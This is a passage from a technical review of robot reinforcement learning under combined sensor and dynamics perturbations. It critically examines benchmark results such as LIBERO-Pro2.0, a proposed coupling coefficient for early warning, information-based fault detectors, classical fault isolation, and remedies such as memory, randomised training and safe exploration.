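Human reviewers checked whether 1,648 perturbed tasks were still possible. The check appears to have covered only single perturbations, because applying each of the 42 perturbations separately to each of LIBERO's 40 tasks gives 1,680 tasks, close to the number checked. The paper does not describe a similar check of the combinations or give the combinations' results task by task.

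A second group of collapses has a similar pattern. In the perturbation D18, the robot loses the object it is carrying, and the object reappears somewhere else within reach. Six of the 20 combinations include D18, and no policy succeeded in more than 23% of runs with any of them. One of the six adds only a reworded instruction. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 18% of runs with D18 alone, 95% with the rewording alone, and 0% with both. On the two tasks from LIBERO's Object group, its success rate fell from 50% with D18 alone to 0% with both. But Fei and colleagues found that removing the instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT on this group of tasks, so the rewording is unlikely to explain the drop to 0%.

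Under some other combinations, policies succeeded much more often than under one of the perturbations alone. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put something down, the five policies succeeded in only 15% to 21% of runs. When the robot's joints were also suddenly displaced, they succeeded in 60% to 81%. The displacement could have helped by delaying the robot until the obstacle had gone. With a moving camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 38% of runs. Adding a similar-looking extra object and a new table texture raised that to 81%, which is harder to explain.

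The simplest explanation is that some perturbations had different settings in the combined tests than in the single ones. Even a difference in timing can matter. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) found that changes in what the robot sees lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they appeared while it was moving than when they were present from the start of the instruction. Of the benchmark's 293 control runs, which follow the whole test procedure but change nothing, 283 reproduced the original exactly. A similar control for LIBERO-Pro2.0 would combine S09 with a second perturbation that has no effect. If success still fell to about 12%, the test procedure would be the cause.

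Many combinations without S09 or D18 did little harm. For example, the five policies succeeded in 75% to 87% of runs when the object colour, table texture and lighting all changed. Rates were similar for a differently sized object on a new table texture.

### Waiting, replaying and resetting

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests three responses to a perturbation during a run. Hold pauses the robot, Retry replays the actions from an undisturbed run of the same task, and Reset returns the robot to its pose before the perturbation. The paper compares each response with letting the policy continue, and applies one perturbation at a time.

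On average, Retry lowered success by 17 to 41 points, but its effect depended strongly on what had gone wrong. These are the results for π0.5:

| Perturbation | Policy continues | Retry |
|---|---|---|
| Camera moves | 16.3% | 98.8% |
| One camera fails | 65.8% | 99.4% |
| Arm and gripper out of step | 83.7% | 21.9% |
| Previous command repeats | 83.3% | 12.5% |
| Carried object lands elsewhere | 65.3% | 0.0% |

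Replaying actions from an undisturbed run works when only the cameras are affected, because the replay does not use them. It usually fails when the arm or the object has moved from its position in that run. The right response therefore depends on the cause, as it did for the drifting robot on wheels. If the camera moved and the object also landed elsewhere, neither continuing nor replaying would be a good choice. The benchmark does not test these responses on combined perturbations, and outside a simulator a robot would rarely have an undisturbed run of the same situation to replay.

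Hold raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, but these gains may be misleading. Each policy's success rate with Hold was identical across ten of the 20 perturbations. For π0.5 it was 93.1%, almost equal to its normal 93.3%, even when the camera had moved. These perturbations may therefore have stopped affecting the robot by the time it resumed. If so, the results show that it helps to wait until a disturbance has passed, but not that it helps to pause during one that lasts. OpenVLA-OFT did 16 points worse with Hold. It also handles interruptions badly in normal conditions, since freezing its camera images for part of an undisturbed run roughly halved its success.

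Reset made little difference on average to four of the policies, with changes between −0.4 and +2.5 points, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 32 points.

### Tests that pair hidden state with changed dynamics

Most of these results provide little evidence about state and dynamics uncertainty together, because few of the tests combine the two. None of the six perturbations that Fei and colleagues paired changes how the robot responds to commands. For example, a new starting pose changes where the arm begins, but the same command still moves it in the same way. The Real-World RL Suite and LIBERO-CTRL include changes in dynamics, but their combined tests apply these changes along with all the other perturbations.

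LIBERO-Pro2.0 does not vary mass, friction, stiffness or damping. It does include faults in carrying out commands, which change the dynamics for a short time. The combination that best matches the question has degraded camera images, a reworded instruction and a fault that makes the robot repeat its previous command. The benchmark also tests the first two without the fault:

| Policy | Command fault alone | Degraded images and rewording | All three |
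|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.4% | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| π0.5 | 83.3% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Anchor-Align | 79.6% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| FastWAM | 86.5% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 70.8% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Adding the command fault changed success by less than two points for each of the five policies, and the combined loss was always smaller than the sum of the single losses. FastWAM almost always failed, but it had already failed about 90% of runs with degraded images alone, so the fault could cause few additional failures. The smaller combined losses are not strong evidence that the perturbations offset each other, because OpenVLA-OFT and Cosmos Policy did about 14 points better with all three perturbations than with the command fault alone, which again suggests that the settings differed.

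Another combination changes the object's size and colour and holds the gripper open during the first grasp attempt. Four policies lost 7 to 19 points more than the additive prediction, while π0.5 lost 6 points less. The gripper fault is a change in dynamics, but the object remains fully visible, so the test involves state uncertainty only if the new size and colour make the object harder to locate.

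The perturbation closest to the delays in the walker experiment applies a fixed delay or changes how often the policy acts. On its own, it reduced success to 5% or less for 15 of the 17 policies. None of the 20 combinations includes it. A combined test would be more informative with a milder delay, because at this strength most policies' success rates are already too low to show an excess loss.

LIBERO-CTRL already contains most of the data needed to test the combination of degraded images and changed actuators directly. Sawada and Kasahara have matched results for each perturbation alone, as well as normal runs from the same initial positions. Testing both together would take only 400 more runs per policy at each severity, plus some repeats to measure chance variation. Analysing stronger and weaker actuators separately would also help, because an average over both could hide a large interaction.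 With the boat, a late sensor did more harm when the thruster was strong and less when it was weak.

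## Detecting joint uncertainty while the system runs

Benchmark tests reveal an excess loss only after it has occurred. A warning during operation could give a controller time to slow down or to probe its dynamics. Banerjee and Goan propose a warning signal called the compound uncertainty coefficient, κ, which is the coupling between state and dynamics in the agent's joint belief b:

κ = I(s; θ | b).

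The agent would compare κ with two thresholds. It would pursue its task as usual when κ is below the lower threshold, prioritize probing when κ is above the upper one, and do some of each in between. In the walker experiment, Banerjee and Goan recorded an approximation of κ but did not use it to choose actions.

### The computable stand-in

Calculating κ exactly requires the full joint belief, which is impractical for a walking robot. Banerjee and Goan replace it with a sum of two scores,

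κ ≈ σθ + σs,

where σθ stands for uncertainty about the dynamics and σs for uncertainty about the state.

To obtain σθ, they trained five small neural networks on 300 steps of undisturbed walking, or 2.4 seconds. Each network learned from a different random sample of these steps. It had to predict the next change in the readings from the current readings o, the action and an acceleration term,

oₜ − 2oₜ₋₁ + oₜ₋₂.

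According to the paper, a one-step action delay reverses the sign of this acceleration but doesn't show up in the change from one reading to the next. The networks stay fixed after training, because further training would fit them to the faulty dynamics and hide the fault.

Let E be the squared prediction error at one step, averaged over the five networks, and let μ₀ and σ₀ be its mean and standard deviation in normal walking. Then

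σθ = clip((E − μ₀) / σ₀, 0, 5) / 5,

where "clip" limits the value to the range from 0 to 5. The score is 0 if the error is no larger than usual and 1 if it is at least five standard deviations above the mean.

The formula for σθ measures the networks' prediction error, although the paper describes disagreement between the networks as the sign of uncertainty. If all five networks predict an advance of 10 millimetres and the robot advances 8, they agree, but each has an error of 2 millimetres. A faulty sensor can also cause such an error, so σθ measures surprise in general, not specifically uncertainty about the dynamics.

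The other score does not depend on the walker's movements at all. It is

σs = PO + Delay · (1 + PO),

where PO is the fraction of readings that the experimenters masked, and Delay is 0.3 times the action delay in steps, up to a maximum of 1.

### How much of the signal comes from the formula

Banerjee and Goan report a mean κ of 0.036 in normal walking, 0.089 with masked sensors, 0.332 with a delay and 0.496 with both. They set the thresholds at 0.2 and 0.5.

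These means make it possible to work out the perturbations. Masking one of the walker's 17 readings adds 1/17, or 0.059, to κ. Masking two would add 0.118, which is already more than the reported 0.089. A one-step delay adds 0.3, and a two-step delay would add 0.6, more than the reported 0.332. The figures therefore fit only one masked reading and a delay of one step, or 0.008 seconds. Subtracting σs leaves the part that the networks measured:

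| Condition | Mean κ | σs, from the formula | σθ, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Masked sensor | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Delay | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.032 |
| Both | 0.496 | 0.376 | 0.120 |

With a delay alone, 0.300 of the 0.332 comes from entering the delay into the formula. The measured part is no higher than in normal walking, so on average the networks did not detect the delay, despite the acceleration input. The paper cites the order of the four means as evidence that the stand-in works, but the order would be the same if σθ were always zero. The formula also makes σs super-additive by including the product of Delay and PO, although that product adds only 0.018 here.

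A new delay could go unreported while a controller is in use. If the controller were given the length of the delay, it could compensate for much of it, as the boat's controller did.

The thresholds have problems too. Banerjee and Goan say the upper threshold of 0.5 lies between 0.332 and 0.496, but it is above both, so the combined condition falls just short of the high-risk range on average. A two-step delay would exceed the threshold even with every sensor working and no prediction error. The known part also changes how much prediction error triggers an alarm. In normal walking, the error must rise 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, but with one masked reading and a one-step delay, a rise of 0.6 is enough.

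The remaining evidence of early warning is the measured part in the combined condition. Its mean of 0.120 is more than three times its mean in any other condition. In the run the paper plots, κ also peaked at 1.376 before the walker's forward speed collapsed. Since σs was 0.376, σθ must have reached its maximum of 1, so the networks' prediction error was at least five standard deviations above normal.

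But a stumbling walker moves in ways that were not in the networks' training data, whatever made it stumble. If it spent 9% of its steps stumbling, with σθ at 1, and otherwise walked normally, the mean would be about 0.12. So the peak may mark the start of the fall rather than a state of confusion before it. Banerjee and Goan do not report how long before the collapse the peak came, how often similar peaks occurred without a fall, or whether κ predicted which of the 120 configurations had excess losses. They rightly call κ a candidate early warning signal that still needs validation at scale.

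### Why adding uncertainties does not measure coupling

The sum of the two uncertainties does not measure their coupling, even if each is measured perfectly. In the earlier cart example, the sum of the separate entropies stayed at 2 bits while the mutual information rose from 0 to 1 bit.

Banerjee and Goan justify the sum as an upper bound:

I(s; θ) ≤ H(s) + H(θ).

The proof assumes that the joint entropy H(s, θ) cannot be negative. That is true for discrete variables such as coins, but positions, speeds and friction are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. Suppose s and θ each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of ρ. Each entropy is ½ log₂(2πe), or 2.05 bits, whatever the correlation. Their mutual information is

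I(s; θ) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.999 it is 4.48 bits, more than the supposed maximum of 4.09. The choice of units matters as well. Measuring both variables in units ten times as large lowers the sum of the entropies to −2.55 bits but leaves the mutual information unchanged, so the bound then fails even for independent variables.

The paper also argues that the sum does not have to be close to κ as long as the two rise and fall together, but they do not necessarily do so. The mutual information is zero at ρ = 0 and 1.2 bits at ρ = 0.9, yet the separate uncertainties are the same in both cases. The sum may still be useful as an alarm for large total uncertainty.

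### Information measures as fault detectors

Other researchers have detected faults without estimating a joint belief. They calculate the mutual information between recorded readings S, actions A and next readings S′ to measure how predictable the robot's behaviour is, rather than what the agent believes.

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to tell sensor faults from actuator faults in this way. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target, fixed its policy and ran it for 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they began adding random noise to either the sensor readings or the actions. They sorted the readings and actions into discrete categories and calculated mutual information over windows of 2,000 steps.

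| Mutual information between | Change with sensor noise | Change with action noise |
|---|---|---|
| Current and next reading | −1.83 bits | −0.80 bits |
| Action and next reading | −0.668 bits | −0.177 bits |
| Current reading and action together, and next reading | −0.589 bits | −0.119 bits |
| Current reading and action | −0.058 bits | +0.003 bits |

Sensor noise corrupts both the current and the next reading, so it weakens every relationship in the table. Action noise enters after the policy has chosen its command, so the command still follows from the reading but predicts the outcome less well.

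The difference in the first three rows could simply reflect how severe the faults were. The sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.32 metres in a workspace one metre across. When Reid and colleagues increased the variance of the action noise tenfold, the first drop grew from 0.80 to 1.32 bits, so a strong actuator fault could look like a weaker sensor fault. The last row is a better clue in principle, but 0.058 bits is tiny compared with the 2.83 bits the trained policy had reached. Counting categories in short records also tends to overestimate mutual information, because chance coincidences look like dependence. The paper details one run out of four, reports no detection rates and does not test both faults together.

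The same team's follow-up, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, is a much larger test. It measures the efficiency of the interaction between an agent and its surroundings as

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

P is the fraction of the total uncertainty in readings, actions and outcomes that the outcomes share with the readings and actions, and it cannot exceed 0.5. The monitor also tracks how uncertain the outcome remains once the reading and action are known, how uncertain the reading and action remain once the outcome is known, and the difference between the two. It raises an alarm if any of the four measures moves more than three standard deviations from its normal mean.

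Hafez and colleagues trained 21 policies for a simulated two-legged runner and exposed each to eight perturbations, one at a time. The perturbations added noise to the actions or the readings, pushed the torso, or strengthened gravity. The monitor detected 89.3% of the 168 cases, compared with 44.0% when the same rule was applied to the reward. The median delay before an alarm was 42 windows for the monitor and 184 for the reward.

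Part of this advantage comes from having four chances to raise an alarm instead of one, but each measure alone still detected between 69% and 73% of cases, well above 44%. The false alarm rate is unknown because the study did not test the monitor on separate undisturbed runs. The study counted an alarm as a detection if it came at any time in the roughly 36,000 steps after a perturbation began, or 120 non-overlapping windows. If a measure followed a bell curve and nothing was wrong, it would still cross the three-standard-deviation limit at least once in about 28% of such runs.

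The monitor would also be too slow to prevent a fall like the walker's. A new window starts every 50 steps, so a delay of 42 windows is 2,100 steps, more than two full-length walker episodes. Hafez and colleagues did not test combined perturbations and left identifying the cause automatically to future work.

The cause may be hard to identify from these measures because they tend to rise and fall together. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated eight information measures for robots controlled by vision-language-action policies. The four that relate readings to actions had correlations of at least 0.95 with one another. This suggests that several such measures may provide little more information than one, although the data came from successful and failed runs, not from deliberate sensor and actuator faults.

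### Separate alarms for sensors and dynamics

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, built a separate alarm for each problem and tested both alarms under combined perturbations. Their sensor alarm measures how far the current readings lie from the normal range, accounting for how the readings usually vary together. Their dynamics alarm uses the prediction error of five networks, much like σθ. But they trained the networks on noisy readings paired with the true changes, so that sensor noise would not look like a change in dynamics.

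The task was to lift a cube with a simulated robot arm. The table shows how often each alarm was active and how often the original policy succeeded without any help from the alarms:

| Condition | Sensor alarm | Dynamics alarm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% | Under 1% | 100% |
| Noisy sensors | 85.2% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Cube twice as heavy | 6.1% | 12.4% | 72.4% |
| Both | 84.6% | 13.8% | 44.6% |

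The alarms distinguished the two problems well, even when both were present. The dynamics alarm was active in only about an eighth of the steps with a heavy cube, because the extra weight has no effect until the arm grasps the cube.

This test directly pairs state uncertainty with dynamics uncertainty, and the combined loss was not greater than the sum of the separate losses. The original policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 36.2% predicted by adding the two losses and 46.2% predicted by multiplying the two effects. Two active alarms can therefore correctly indicate two problems without indicating an extra loss from their interaction.

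The controller succeeded more often when it matched its response to the problem detected. Kumar and colleagues averaged several sensor readings when the sensor alarm was active and weakened the arm's commands by 30% when the dynamics alarm was active. With both perturbations, this raised success to 80.4%. A controller that applied both responses whenever either alarm was active reached 59.4%, and with the heavy cube alone it did slightly worse than the original policy. The 80.4% is optimistic for a real robot, because the simulator produced the extra readings from the true state of the cube and the arm.

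### Classical fault isolation

Engineers worked out the conditions for telling faults apart long before they used neural networks for the task. The usual method calculates signals called residuals from commands and sensor readings. Residuals stay near zero if nothing is wrong. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019) sets out the conditions for linear systems. Each fault has a signature, the pattern of residuals that respond to it, and engineers can isolate a single fault when the signatures differ.

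Suppose a boat starts from a known position and receives a command to move 1 metre. It has two position sensors with negligible noise. Let the residuals r₁ and r₂ be each sensor's reading minus the expected position, in metres. If the thruster moves the boat only 0.8 metres, both residuals are −0.2. If the thruster works but sensor 1 reads 0.2 metres too low, r₁ is −0.2 and r₂ is zero. With sensor 1 alone, the two faults would produce the same residual.

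If sensor 2 is reliable, the boat can separate simultaneous faults in the thruster and sensor 1, because the residual r₂ gives the thruster error and r₁ − r₂ gives the error in sensor 1. Varga shows that isolating any number of simultaneous faults generally requires at least as many measurements as possible faults and unknown disturbances combined.

Now suppose sensor 2 can fail as well. There are three possible faults but still only two measurements. In the table, 1 means that a residual responds:

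| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of these | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each single fault has its own signature, but every pair of faults normally produces the same one. The boat's diagnostic system can then detect that there is more than one fault but can't identify which two. If both sensors have the same error, the pattern even matches that of a thruster fault. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) notes that combining the signatures of single faults can sometimes isolate simultaneous ones, if the combination differs from each single-fault signature. Here the combination usually does differ, but it is the same for all three pairs. A diagnostic system can therefore pass every test with single faults and still fail to identify which faults are combined.

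The pattern of errors over time can help distinguish a sensor fault from a change in dynamics if the agent knows more about the possible faults. With one sensor and repeated commands, the error from a weak thruster grows at every step, while a constant sensor error does not. But a sensor error that drifts at the same rate would produce the same readings. In nonlinear systems such as robots, the ability to tell faults apart can also depend on the state. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that one class of residuals cannot isolate a fault at states where the fault's effect on the readings is a combination of other faults' effects. The agent may then be able to tell the faults apart by moving to a different state.

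### Testing a coupling detector

The most direct test of a coupling detector would use a problem small enough to calculate the joint belief exactly. Researchers could then compare the detector's output with the true κ, including in cases where the separate uncertainties are the same but the coupling differs. The sum σθ + σs would fail this test because it would have the same value in all of those cases.

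For a robot, the test would need normal runs, runs with each perturbation alone and runs with both, repeated over several training seeds and many perturbation strengths. It should include combinations whose losses add or offset each other, since a detector that raises an alarm for every combination would be little use. The detector should receive only information the robot would have in operation, which excludes the length of an unexpected delay. Researchers should also compare κ with simpler signals, such as torso tilt, prediction error alone, or two separate alarms, to see whether measuring coupling improves the warning.

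The thresholds should come from separate normal runs of the complete system. When Kumar and colleagues set their dynamics threshold from stored data, the alarm was active in more than 98% of normal steps, and they had to recalibrate it with the robot running. Other parts of the design can follow Yang and colleagues, who set their thresholds using successful runs and report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm. They also cut all runs to the same length, so that the detector could not benefit from failed runs lasting longer, and tested the detector on robots and policies it had not trained on. For a walker, a test should also measure how long before a fall the alarm comes and whether the controller can still prevent the fall at that point.

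*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge uncertainty scores by how well they identify regret, meaning a predictor's error beyond that of the best possible predictor, instead of by related tasks such as spotting unfamiliar data. By that standard, κ should be judged by how well its high values identify the configurations with an excess loss. In the walker experiment, only 16 of the 120 configurations had a meaningful excess loss, so even a low false-alarm rate could make a large share of the alarms false. A detector that flagged 90% of those 16 and 10% of the other 104 would raise about 14 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

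## Whether memory, joint training or deliberate probing reduces the excess loss

A warning of joint uncertainty is useful only if the controller has a better way to act. Researchers have tried giving policies a memory, training them on many possible faults, planning for the worst case and adding rewards for informative actions. Seeing which remedies work can also help explain the combined losses. If the agent falls because it can't tell a wrong state estimate from changed dynamics, better information should help. If the two perturbations instead make the feedback loop unstable, gentler commands should help even when the agent never learns what is wrong.

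To measure how a remedy affects excess loss, researchers need four returns, both with and without the remedy: the normal return, the return under each perturbation alone, and the return under both. If these are 100, 80, 70 and 20 without the remedy, the excess loss is 30. A remedy that raised all four by 10 would leave the excess loss at 30. A remedy that changed them to 100, 95, 90 and 30 would raise it to 55, even though no return fell. An engineer choosing a controller should therefore compare returns under both perturbations, and use the excess loss to check whether a remedy acts on the interaction. None of the studies of remedies below reports all eight returns.

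### Memory

The walker in the main experiment had a memory and had never trained with missing readings, but Jeen and colleagues trained their agents with incomplete information. The agents learned from recorded movements without rewards, then had to perform tasks such as walking and jumping with no further training. For memory, the agents used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a running summary of past readings and actions.

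In one experiment the readings were noisy or went blank in 20% of steps. In another, the agents trained on robots with half and one and a half times the normal mass and damping, and then controlled robots with double the normal values. The table gives average scores without and with the GRU:

| Robot | Noisy readings | Blank readings | Doubled mass and damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 339, 434 | 76, 511 | 316, 478 |
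| Quadruped | 155, 711 | 117, 673 | 333, 704 |
| Cheetah | 213, 150 | 182, 173 | 369, 586 |

Adding a GRU as memory helped with both poor readings and changed dynamics, except on the cheetah with poor readings, where the differences were no larger than about one standard deviation between training seeds. Agents that were given only their four most recent observations and actions scored lower than agents without memory in five of six tests with changed dynamics. The study never combined poor readings with changed dynamics, so it does not show whether the GRU could handle both at once.

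Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory on four simulated robots, including Walker2d, in *When Sensors Fail*. They trained PPO agents for a million steps while groups of sensors failed and recovered, with eight seeds per design. A Transformer, which can look back directly at individual past readings, had the highest median return on all four robots. Networks that compress the past into a running summary, including GRUs and state-space models, often did no better than a policy without memory. In earlier experiments by Jeen and colleagues, however, replacing the GRU with a Transformer or a state-space model lowered the walker's scores. The best kind of memory seems to depend on the training method and the kind of sensor failure.

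The sensor failures in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiment were also very short. At each step, a working group of sensors failed with probability 55% and a failed group recovered with probability 90%. Each sensor therefore worked only about 61% of the time, but nine in ten group outages lasted a single step. The agents also received a signal showing which readings were missing. A sensor that stays off for a whole episode is a different problem, because the agent soon has no recent reading from it.

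The dynamics never changed in these tests, but a theorem in the paper suggests how they could matter. It bounds the average loss from missing readings by

L_Q · L_π · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)hᵢ / (1 − γ),

where pᵢ is the fraction of time that sensor i works and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how strongly the actions depend on the readings, and L_Q how strongly the future return depends on the actions. L_Q depends on the dynamics. If a heavier torso makes a wrong action twice as costly, the bound on the loss from the sensors doubles. This is only an upper limit, but it suggests a remedy that requires no diagnosis, which is to train a policy that reacts less strongly to its readings.

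An agent with memory may score higher for reasons other than recovering the hidden state. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained agents on simulated robots with some readings removed. On the walker and a four-legged robot, agents that had memory but saw only positions did better than agents that saw everything but had no memory. The memory network must have helped in some other way, for example by making learning easier. Researchers can check for this by giving the same memory network the full state and measuring how much it still improves the score.

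### Training on combined perturbations

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for a range of simulated conditions. Whether the simulator also combines the changes can matter a great deal, as the boat from the earlier sections shows. Suppose its controller uses the rule u = −k × (latest reading), has no memory and can choose only the gain k. The thruster may be normal or 80% too strong, and the position reading may be current or one step late. The table compares the usual gain with gains that minimize the average variance over different sets of training conditions:

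| Training conditions | k | Normal | Strong thruster | Late reading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual rule) | 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 7.28 | Grows without limit |
| Normal and each perturbation alone | 0.545 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 2.45 | 36 |
| All four conditions | 0.36 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 2.50 | 2.73 |

The controller with k = 0.545 does well in every condition it trained for. If the separate effects of the two perturbations simply added, its variance under both would be 2.19, but it is 36 because the system is close to its stability limit. Including the combined condition in training lowers the gain further and almost eliminates the excess, but the variance in normal conditions is then 1.69 instead of 1.01.

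The last controller never identifies which fault it has. If a walker without memory also stopped falling after training on combined perturbations, that would be evidence that its earlier falls did not result from a failure to identify what was causing them.

Designers of legged robots have trained networks to estimate hidden conditions during operation. In Rapid Motor Adaptation (2021), a walking policy first trains in a simulator that gives it a short code for properties such as friction and payload. A second network then learns to estimate this code from the robot's recent readings and commands, because the code isn't available on a real robot. DreamWaQ (2023) trains a single network to estimate both the speed of the robot's body, which is part of its state, and a code for its surroundings. This is a form of joint estimation, but it produces a single estimate rather than a joint belief.

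A single estimate can be misleading when several explanations fit the observations. A network that minimizes squared error would average the two remaining possibilities and match neither, as the extended Kalman filter does in the cart example. A policy that receives the whole history does not have to reduce it to such an average. Both methods learn only from the conditions in their simulators, so engineers have to decide in advance which faults to include and whether to combine them.

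### Worst-case planning

A robust policy's caution depends on what its worst case includes. Suppose a robot has ten turns and two buttons, only one of which works. On each turn, pressing the working button earns 1 point, pressing the other earns nothing, and a safe alternative earns 0.6. If the same button works throughout, the robot can try one, switch if it fails, and earn at least 9 points. If the working button can change every turn, past presses don't reveal which one works now, and the most the robot can guarantee is 6 points, by choosing the safe alternative every turn. A planner that allows for such changes when none can occur gives up at least 3 points and never learns which button works.

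Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* that methods for robust POMDPs often let the environment change completely at each step, which can make them too cautious. They instead assume that the environment follows one model from a known list throughout. The agent can't see the full state or tell which model applies.

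The algorithm, RFPG, starts with a policy that has a small, fixed number of memory states. It finds the model on which this policy does worst, takes ten steps to improve the policy on that model, and then looks for the worst model again. To avoid checking every model separately, it groups the parts that many of them share. It keeps the best policy found before time runs out.

In a small example, a robot has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can't observe its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row, and wind sometimes blows it south. Under a policy designed for one obstacle location, the robot hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two grids. The robust policy has two memory states and a collision risk of at most about 2%. Under this policy, the robot works out which grid it is in from what it observes on the way, without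 any extra reward for information.

Galesloot and colleagues then tested RFPG on six sets of 81 to about 131,000 models, with a time limit of one hour. They scored each policy by its worst result across the full set. On the largest set, the best competing method reached 64% of RFPG's score. On a set of 1,600 models, however, a simpler method scored 10% higher than RFPG, and RFPG scored 23% higher when it trained on only ten of the models. Searching all 1,600 may have left RFPG too little time to improve the policy.

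One variant of RFPG trained on a random model in each round, much like domain randomisation. It did almost as well as RFPG on a set of 140 models, but much worse and less consistently on the largest set. The score counts only the worst model, which favours RFPG because random selection prepares a policy for typical models. Every test had both a hidden state and an unknown model, so the results do not show whether RFPG reduced an interaction between them or improved performance overall.

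Banerjee and Goan warn that a controller that plans for the worst sensor problem and the worst change in dynamics together can become too cautious to act if the plan covers combinations that cannot occur. Choosing each worst case separately can also miss the worst combination, since the boat's weak thruster was worse than the normal one only when there was no lag. A planner should therefore evaluate whole combinations, as RFPG does, and leave out the impossible ones.

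### Rewards for information

Another route to dual control is to reward informative actions. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, do this during training. Their agent learns several models of the dynamics and rewards and receives a bonus for actions whose outcomes the models predict differently. At each state, it chooses a policy π to maximize the average of

Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ² / σ²).

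Q is the expected return, and the second term encourages varied actions. The last term is a bonus in which σⱼ is the models' disagreement about the j-th quantity they predict and σ is the size of the random noise. If the disagreement is 2 millimetres and the noise is 1 millimetre, the bonus is log 5, or 1.61. It falls to 0.22 once more data has reduced the disagreement to 0.5 millimetres. Noise alone adds no bonus as long as the models predict the same average outcome.

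Agents trained this way outperformed those trained with the other methods in the study on standard control tasks, including controlling a humanoid from camera images. However, the formula assumes that the agent sees its state and that the dynamics stay fixed. The study shows that the bonus can improve training, but it does not show that a robot can use the bonus to diagnose a fault while walking.

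*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines probing with a limit on risk. The agent keeps a set of dynamics models that fit the data and considers a policy safe only if its expected cost stays within the limit under all of them. It first explores by choosing the safe policy whose outcomes are most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, which can make more policies count as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent stops choosing policies for their uncertainty and maximizes reward instead.

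With high probability, the expected safety cost provably stays within its limit in every episode if the state is visible, the dynamics are smooth and at least one policy is already known to be safe. The number of exploration episodes the agent needs also has a proven upper bound, but this bound grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length raises it at least 64-fold. In experiments with a pendulum and a cart-pole, the agent incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration, but it later earned less reward than versions that had explored without this caution.

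For robots with cameras, As and colleagues use an ensemble of networks that learn a hidden state from the images. The agent collects the first 200,000 of its five million steps with no safety penalty. On three navigation tasks with rare rewards, it then broke its safety limit only once. This is encouraging evidence that safe exploration can work when the state is partly hidden, but these tests did not degrade the sensors and change the dynamics together. The proof also assumes that the agent starts with a safe policy, and a robot whose wheel has just come loose may not have one, because the policy that was safe before the fault may no longer be safe.

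### The proposed adaptive safety architecture

Banerjee and Goan propose a controller that probes when necessary. It uses κ, their coupling measure, to set the weight α in the objective

task reward + α · (information about θ) − λ · risk.

As κ rises, α grows from near zero and the permitted risk falls. The robot with the loose wheel would stop driving to its goal and shift its weight or swing its legs to find out which wheel was loose. It would then continue cautiously and speed up as its uncertainty fell. Banerjee and Goan call their objective MaxInfoRL, but the version used by Sukhija and colleagues has no risk term and does not depend on κ. Banerjee and Goan report no test of this loop, so it is unknown whether it would have prevented the walker's falls.

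The frozen networks behind κ cannot learn from a probe. Banerjee and Goan acknowledge this and suggest adding a second set of networks that keeps learning, while the frozen set continues to measure uncertainty. But the frozen networks would keep making errors while the fault lasted, even after the second set had learned the new dynamics. Learning does not change the rest of κ either, so a lasting delay of two steps would keep κ above the threshold for prioritizing probes, and the robot might never return to its task. The controller would need a measure that falls as the second set of networks improves.

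The information term could also undervalue useful probes. In the cart example, neither driving forward nor reading a compass reveals anything about the wiring on its own, but doing both reveals it with certainty. An agent that looks one step ahead and values only information about θ would assign each action a value of zero. It could avoid this by planning several steps ahead or by valuing information about state and dynamics together.

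Lowering the permitted risk as κ rises may also rule out the most informative action, because a strong probe can be both the most informative and the most dangerous. In the two-step boat problem, a large enough penalty for straying too far made it best not to probe at all. Banerjee and Goan leave open how the risk limit should depend on κ, but suggest that the controller could learn this by practicing with many different faults.

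### When probing could add something

The best argument against a separate reward for probing is that ordinary training may already produce the right probes. In the two-step problem with a thruster of unknown sign, a moderate probe lowered the expected total cost. An agent that practised on many boats, half with reversed thrusters, could discover this probe by minimizing that cost alone. It would need memory to use the result, but it would not need an estimate of κ or a bonus for probing. The grid robot likewise learned to identify its surroundings because this helped it reach the exit.

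Probing may also come too late or be unnecessary. The simulated walker can fall within a second or two, and a probe that disturbs its balance could make it fall sooner. For the boat, a gain of 0.36 worked acceptably in all four conditions without any diagnosis. The robot arm with two separate alarms also did much better under both perturbations without deliberate probing.

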